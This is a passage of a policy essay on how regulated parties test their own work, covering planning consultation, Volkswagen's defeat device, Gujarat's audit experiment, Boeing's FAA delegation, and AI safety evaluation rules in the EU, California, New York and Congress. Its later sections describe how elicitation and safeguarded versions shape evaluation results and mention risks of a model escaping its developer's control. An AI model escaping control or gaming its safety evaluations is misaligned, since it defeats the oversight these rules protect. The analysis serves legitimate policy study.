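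3. It took account of the responses and described them, and what it had done about them, in a consultation report.
4. When it applied, the Planning Inspectorate asked the councils whether the consultation had been adequate.
5. The Inspectorate then had 28 days from receiving the application to accept or reject it, and could reject it if the applicant had not met its duties.

The design gave strong protection at the notice step, because local councils know where the schools are. It gave less protection in the handling of responses. The councils formally commented on whether the applicant had consulted and publicised the project as the Act required, but not on whether it had met its separate duty to take account of what people said. The work that called for the most judgement therefore received less outside checking, although objectors could later write to the inspectors themselves.

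The UK Government's *Guide to the Planning and Infrastructure Bill* describes a commitment to streamline these requirements after feedback on a working paper. Ministers then went further and removed the duty to consult before applying, through the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, told Parliament in April 2025 that the duty had become a box-ticking exercise. He said applicants were producing longer and more technical documents that communities found hard to follow, and were reluctant to improve a project after consulting on it because they might have to consult again. The government reported that the average time spent on the pre-application stage had risen from 14 months in 2013 to 27 months in 2021, and hoped to save up to a year on a typical project.

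The duty was already in force in 2013, so it can't by itself explain why the time nearly doubled. Projects may have become more complex, or applicants more nervous. The rules gave applicants reason to be nervous, because they risked having the whole application rejected if they consulted too little, whereas consulting too much only lost them time. An applicant's lawyer would sensibly recommend another round of letters, even if nobody had anything new to say.

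Removing the duty deals with that incentive but also ends the councils' statutory comment on how well the applicant consulted. Objectors can still write to the inspectors after the application goes in, but by then the design is largely settled and the main advantage of early contact is gone. A narrower reform might have kept the duty but let applicants make requested improvements without consulting again.

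### Meeting the rule and missing its purpose

Volkswagen broke the law, unlike the English applicants who held an extra round of consultation to be safe, but its case shows even more clearly how a detailed test can stop serving its purpose. American regulators limit the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust, and manufacturers do much of the testing needed to get a model approved. The standard test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. A fixed schedule makes results comparable and leaves the tester little discretion, which a regulator would want if the tester also sells the car.

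It also made the test easy to recognise. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully only during tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first evidence by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

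American law already banned devices that defeat emissions controls, so part of this had been foreseen. But the ban was not enough while the test stayed predictable and indoors.

Carmakers in Europe could lower their official emissions with much less risk of breaking the law, because the test procedure let them prepare a car with low-resistance tyres and a fully charged battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures for new cars with fuel use on the road. Official emissions fell much faster than real ones, which were about 9% higher than the official figures in 2001 and 42% higher in 2015. Part of the growing gap came from the latitude in the test procedure.

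A proponent in an approval process can satisfy a notice list or a set of indicators and still miss the people most affected. It can write to every address within the prescribed distance, hold the prescribed number of meetings and report a high satisfaction score from the people who came, while the families on the truck route hear nothing. South Australia's charter sets principles instead of minimum periods, which makes it harder to satisfy mechanically but also makes a breach harder to prove. A regulator can get some of the benefit of both approaches by fixing a few minimum steps and keeping the power to order more when those steps don't reach the people most affected.

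## Checking the proponent's work

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen measured the exhaust themselves, on roads the company hadn't chosen. Most regulators have some way of checking a proponent's work, but "checking" covers at least four different jobs. Suppose a developer's consultant is preparing the flood study for the factory site:

- Supervision means watching the work as it happens, with the power to give instructions. An official approves the consultant's method, reads the drafts and asks for another run of the model.
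- Independent re-evaluation means doing the analysis again. A second hydrologist takes the rainfall data and works out the flood level without starting from the consultant's answer.
- An audit compares records with a standard, usually on a sample. The auditor picks some of the consultant's files and asks whether they follow the prescribed method.
- An inspection means looking at the thing itself. Somebody visits the site and measures the height of the ground.

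A supervisor can correct a mistake early, when it is easy to fix, but she will find it awkward to condemn a study she has approved stage by stage. An auditor can miss anything the prescribed method doesn't cover. An inspector sees the site on only one day, which the developer may have known in advance. Re-evaluation probably catches the most problems, but the regulator pays for much of the study twice, and the second hydrologist can still go wrong if the first one selected the data.

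### What makes a checker independent

All four jobs are less useful if the checker has to please the proponent. Whether the checker has to do so depends mainly on who selects, pays and instructs them, and on who can dismiss them.

A developer that selects its own checker can look for a lenient one. If the developer also pays the checker, she may worry about getting the next contract, even when the fee for this one is fixed. The developer can also limit the check through its instructions, which is easier to overlook. A hydrologist asked to confirm that the flood level follows from the stated assumptions will not say much about the assumptions themselves. The power to dismiss a checker can influence her report even if the developer never uses it, because a checker who knows she can be replaced may soften her report before the developer complains.

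Removing one of these powers may achieve little if the developer keeps the others. A developer that has to accept the regulator's first choice of checker but can dismiss her may go through three checkers until it finds one it likes. But a developer can pay for the check without controlling the checker, for instance through a fee to a regulator that then picks the hydrologist and writes the brief. That protects the check from the developer, though not from an official who badly wants the flats approved. Picking the hydrologist at random from a list of qualified people prevents both the developer and the official from choosing her.

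### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the polluters held most of these powers. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its auditor. Much of the auditor's work was inspection, with three visits a year to measure air and water pollution. The auditor reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

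The scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants said they paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

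The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
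3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

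| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-tests in the same narrow band | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers. In the re-tests, 59% of them exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors clearly continued to understate emissions.

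Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference was presumably due to their incentives, rather than to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the gap to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

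The experiment could not show how much each change contributed. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and 473 plants were too few to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more can still invent readings if nobody re-tests them. Re-tests help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

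Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone in that group at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80% reduction.

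The experiment lasted two years, and re-testers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

India has since adopted part of this design nationally. Its new rules, dated 29 August 2025 (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*), include random allocation of auditors (Govindarajan, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). However, industries may also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). If regulators come to rely on those privately commissioned audits, the old conflict of interest could return.

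### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

American aviation gives the proponent a larger role than Gujarat's old system did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded the range of work it could delegate to whole companies, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

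The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in 2024, explains that more than 1,000 people in a special unit at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. They legally represent the FAA in this work and must act independently of Boeing, their employer.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Boeing's unit |
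|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The plant | Nobody: the choice is random | Boeing, from its own staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Boeing |
| Who sets the task | The court's scheme | The court's scheme | The FAA |
| Who can end the checker's work | The plant or the regulator | The regulator | Boeing or the FAA |

This arrangement failed in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft updated a 1960s design, and Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots didn't know it existed. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in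 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The FAA had granted the approval itself, but it relied on Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, yet the FAA did not fully understand those assessments until after the first crash. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency had formal authority over MCAS but little real authority.

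Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the company did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the findings. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In 2016, at least one Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns within the company but did not pass them on to the agency.

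The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report, and its language about Boeing is harsh, but the Inspector General's finding about MCAS is consistent with it. Earlier FAA enforcement cases, settled in 2015, had also found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. In a later survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 54% thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% believed that outside influence on it was affecting safety.

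A company can still influence a test that the regulator runs itself. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

### Reforms since the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act makes it unlawful for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with employees in the units that represent the FAA, and it requires the agency to approve new members. It also requires manufacturers to adopt safety management systems and the FAA to give more attention to how pilots interact with an aircraft. Boeing still employs and pays the members of its unit.

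The Act also ordered the 2024 review, in which a panel of aviation specialists conducted more than 250 interviews. By then Boeing had separated the unit's management from the engineers who design its aircraft, which the panel thought left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough. The supervisor who set an engineer's pay could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their assignments were changed without their asking.

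The specialists also heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight staff and the unit's members, without consulting either group. Even an engineer who is protected from her employer can be overruled if the regulator's managers side with the company. These accounts came from interviews, so they don't show how often this happened. Boeing might have helped to settle that, but it gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations.

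An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had let Boeing issue these certificates, but took the task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return it to Boeing in 2023. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), the Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

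The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that findings on production quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation in May 2025, for three years.

Alternating weeks is a much better test than three inspections. Still, everyone at Boeing knew the comparison was under way, and people may be stricter when they expect someone to compare their work, as Gujarat's auditors were. The FAA says it will keep inspecting and auditing the production lines, which should preserve some of that pressure. We also learn little about design approval from the comparison. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have correctly confirmed that a new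 MAX matched that design and still sent out a dangerous aircraft.

### The case for delegation in aviation

Defenders of the system can point to a long safety record, and some form of delegation existed for nearly all of that time. The DOT Office of Inspector General began its critical review by calling the FAA's safety record historically excellent, and the FAA said its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

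The other argument is about staffing. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. If the FAA made every finding itself, it would have to hire a huge number of people, keep manufacturers waiting for years, or sign papers its staff couldn't properly assess. The last option would look more independent than the present system but might be less safe.

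The MAX case gives this argument some unexpected support. At least one of Boeing's representatives noticed a problem in 2016, so the company had people who knew enough to catch it, but the concern never reached the FAA. That is a reason to fix how such people report and who controls their careers. The 2024 review recommended changes of this kind without calling for an end to delegation.

We can't tell from aviation's safety record how much delegation contributed to it. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and crash investigators also keep people alive, and nobody has run a similar system without delegation for comparison. Failures are also easier to notice in aviation than in planning, because a crash brings investigators from several countries, while an unfair summary of objections can go unnoticed.

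### When cheating doesn't pay

A check is also supposed to deter cheating, and a simple condition describes when it will. If a proponent cares only about money and keeps whatever it gains, cheating loses money on average when

*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. Suppose a false flood study is worth $10 million to the developer. With a penalty of $50 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 20%. With a penalty of $1 million, no rate of detection is enough, because even a developer that is certain to be caught comes out $9 million ahead.

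If a cheat who is caught loses the $10 million as well as paying the penalty, the expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, which is negative when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *F*). The threshold falls to about 17% for the larger penalty and 91% for the smaller one.

The chance of detection is usually lower than the rate of checking. If a regulator checks 20% of flood studies and detects 80% of the false ones it checks, and half of those detections lead to a penalty, then *p* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8%. A $50 million penalty then has an expected cost of $4 million, well below the gain.

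Gujarat's plants behaved roughly as the condition predicts, with better detection doing little where the penalty was weak. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. When auditors became more truthful, the dirtiest plants accounted for the whole reduction in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

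A penalty deters violations only if the regulator is prepared to impose it. In the 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke its promises. By June 2019 the FAA had not sought any of the additional money, although the Washington Post reported that the company had missed some of its obligations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called these sums insignificant beside Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion between 2010 and 2015. That comparison is a little unfair, because the penalty should be compared with what Boeing saved through the violations, which may have been far less. Still, a regulator that depends on one or two large companies may hesitate to punish them as heavily as the formula requires.

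The formula also leaves out reputation. An aircraft maker can lose far more in cancelled orders than in fines, so the true penalty is larger. But concern for reputation can also discourage strictness when the customer wants a lenient answer. Under Gujarat's old system, a strict auditor risked losing clients, although Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy could raise an auditor's fees even there.

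The penalty may also fall on someone other than the person who decides to cheat. A manager facing a deadline this month may care little about a fine the company might pay in five years. A company that a developer sets up for a single site may have few assets to pay a fine with. Where no rule requires disclosure, as with Boeing's simulator test, keeping quiet isn't an offence, so there is no violation to detect or punish.

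The formula also doesn't cover unintended bias like that of the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments. A heavier penalty might make such people more careful, but they would still have to notice their mistakes.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided this problem because it depended only on how closely auditors matched the re-test. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, whether the cause was dishonesty, carelessness or sincere optimism.

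This works best when somebody can measure the same thing twice. Two fair-minded people may summarise 900 letters quite differently, so a regulator couldn't sensibly pay a consultant according to how closely her summary matched a second one. But it could ask a second reader to check whether the summary mentions every concern in 50 randomly chosen letters. If 45 of the 900 letters mention the danger to the school, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only one letter mentions it, the chance falls to about 6%.

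## How AI developers test their own models under public rules

An AI company that wants to release a new model also runs most of the tests that show whether releasing it would be dangerous. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Companies have good reasons to run these evaluations themselves, since they know the model best and have the computers to run it. But an evaluation takes a good deal of judgement, and governments have so far prescribed little about how to exercise it.

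### The steps of a safety evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

Testing starts with choosing a risk and writing a scenario that describes the attacker, the target and the help the model would give. An amateur would need help from start to finish, while a professional gang might need help with only one difficult stage, so a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other.

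Next the company sets a threshold, the result at which it will treat the model as dangerous. It might decide that a model able to complete 20 of 40 practice break-ins needs stronger safeguards before release. There is no scientific reason to pick 20, and the company can also decide whether to set the number before or after seeing early scores.

The company then picks a version of the model to test. Besides the version it plans to sell, it may keep one that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the model can complete 60% of the tasks, but the version for sale refuses 80% of requests, whatever the task. The version for sale will then score about 12%. That score is a reasonable measure of how the safeguards cope with somebody who simply asks for help, but it badly understates what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around the refusals.

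Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can give it better instructions, software tools, more computing time, extra training on similar tasks or more attempts. If the model completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. If the danger threshold is 50%, the same model looks safe after one attempt and dangerous after fifty. Extra attempts usually help less than this, because the model can't do some tasks however often it tries. The right number of attempts to allow depends on the scenario. An attacker who can practise in private has as many attempts as he can pay for, but one whose first mistake sets off an alarm may get only one.

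Staff then run the tasks and score them. They have to decide whether a model that entered the network but never reached the patient records has completed the task, and whether to rerun a task that failed because of a software fault.

The result still needs interpreting. If the model completes 18 of the 40 tasks, it scores 45%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%. The company could accurately report either that the model scored below the threshold or that its true success rate could be above it.

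Finally, the company writes a report and decides whether to release the model. It controls all these steps unless a law or contract provides otherwise. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests the model or checks the company's tests. The evaluator may repeat some of the work, but usually depends on the company for access.

A South Australian developer may run nearly every step of a rezoning, but the Minister decides whether to approve it. An AI company usually also decides whether to release its model, so it has more control than procedural delegation alone would give it.

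### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main testing duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

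Despite the word "standardised", most of the detail on testing comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, rather than from an official test. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from AI companies and others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their models. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

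The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, limits the company's choices at each step but rarely removes them:

| Step | What the company controls | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | The scenarios, and any further risks | Four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
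| Setting a threshold | Where the danger levels lie | Measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Choosing the version | Which versions to test | Testers' access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Elicitation | Tools, instructions and number of attempts | At least the effort that relevant attackers could make, and conditions that match expected use |
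| Running and scoring | The tasks and the marking | Rigorous, reproducible tests and enough time, with 20 business days suggested for most |
| Interpreting | The size of the safety margin | A margin that allows for weak elicitation and other uncertainty |
| Reporting | The text of the report | A full report to the regulator, with at least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Deciding on release | The decision | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria |

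Under the Code, the company in the example couldn't ignore cyberattacks or rely on a single attempt at each task if real attackers would make fifty. But it would still choose the 40 tasks, set the threshold at half, and judge whether 45% was comfortably below it. The Code uses the word "appropriate" throughout, which leaves much of this to the company's judgement until the regulator objects.

The Code also requires tests by independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. The earlier model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the safety chapter came out. But the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of ability, apart from negligible differences, so a company's most capable new model will rarely qualify. The second exception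 is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the regulator. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This definition doesn't mention fees, and it is unclear when a firm with only a few clients would count as financially dependent on one of them. The company must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and it must not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

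After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements don't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, doesn't approve models before release. A company that has signed the Code must supply its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office therefore has little chance to object before people are using the model.

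The Commission does have strong powers afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

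The power to rerun the tests could give a regulator a good deal of real authority, provided it has staff who know how to run them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter seem to have worried about staffing. When the Code came out, they urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and to hire faster and at higher salaries. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading AI companies even though it had no regulation to enforce.

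The Act has separate rules for "high-risk systems", such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Most of these follow a route called internal control, set out in Annex VI, in which no outside body takes part. The provider checks that its own quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and that the technical documentation shows the product does too. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

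Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own product complies, a job usually done by the regulator, subject to later inspection. This may be tolerable for a recruitment tool, because rejected applicants and employers can complain and the provider can correct the software. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the provider may not be able to correct it in time.

### California and New York

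California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is much less demanding. Its full duties apply only to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, assessing whether a model has reached them, and using third parties to check the results. The law doesn't prescribe any particular use of third parties. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of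 its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely overestimates its model's safety will therefore often be within the law, like the planning consultant who thinks her unfair summary is fair.

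An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, but legislators removed this requirement, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments. On this reading, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

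That is probably right about the law's wording, but few large companies would want to publish such a document. Vague commitments are more likely because they attract less criticism and are harder to break. A company may also write one policy for the state and another for itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. The reason may be innocent, since lawyers are careful about what they make legally binding, but the state can then enforce only the compliance framework.

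New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, large developers must publish and follow their own frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

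New York's law, however, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that office issues detailed requirements for frameworks, companies will have less freedom than the statute alone gives them.

### Who writes the test

These laws give companies different amounts of freedom over how they test:

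| Arrangement | AI laws | Closest example from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator writes the test procedure | None of these | The laboratory test that Volkswagen cheated |
| The regulator requires testing but leaves the method open | EU AI Act, both Article 55 and Annex VI | South Australia's engagement charter |
| The developer must follow its own published policy | SB 53; the RAISE Act from January 2027 | A proponent that writes its own engagement plan without anyone having to approve it |

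The EU's Code is the closest thing to a regulator's procedure for testing AI models, but it is voluntary and lets companies choose most of the tasks and thresholds. It would therefore be misleading to say that AI companies test their models under a regulator's procedure. Europe may move towards prescribed tests as standards develop, because Article 55 already refers to standardised protocols.

The table also simplifies the differences between the laws. A company that signs the Code writes its own safety framework too, and much of what the AI Office checks is whether the company has followed it. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on both the Code and SB 53, so a company could plausibly satisfy Europe and California with much the same document. But European officials can decide that the framework isn't good enough,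 whereas California's law gives officials little basis for doing so.

A prescribed test isn't always better, because a company can prepare for it, as Volkswagen did. AI models have also improved so quickly that a test written into law might be too easy within a year. But a regulator that lets companies choose their own methods has to judge whether each method was good enough, which takes more expertise than checking whether a company followed a fixed procedure.

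### Proposals in Washington

Congress has considered several bills that would change who writes or runs the tests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, comes closest to having the regulator write the test procedure. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the largest models would have to take part in standardised and sometimes classified tests at the Department of Energy before release. They would also have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request.

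The main rival to Anthropic's proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with company size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate. The commentator amuse explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that very large developers are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

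Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill doesn't prescribe a testing method. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, sees this as a strength because competing organisations could improve their methods. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

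Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

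In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that companies publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. To stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator, Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress disappointed many people who wanted stronger rules. The news outlet Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its main provisions:

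- Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess each company and its models.
- The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a specified kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
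- That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only a federal judge could order the block.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces his comments. Bullock thought the draft's main weaknesses were its lack of rulemaking powers and limited power to shut down models in an emergency, but he preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information and on employing auditors continuously. He also saw a possible case for narrower emergency powers, since a president might use broad ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some reason to worry about that, because the government had made it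 suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz was less forgiving and thought the company had put reducing its own political and business risks ahead of safety.

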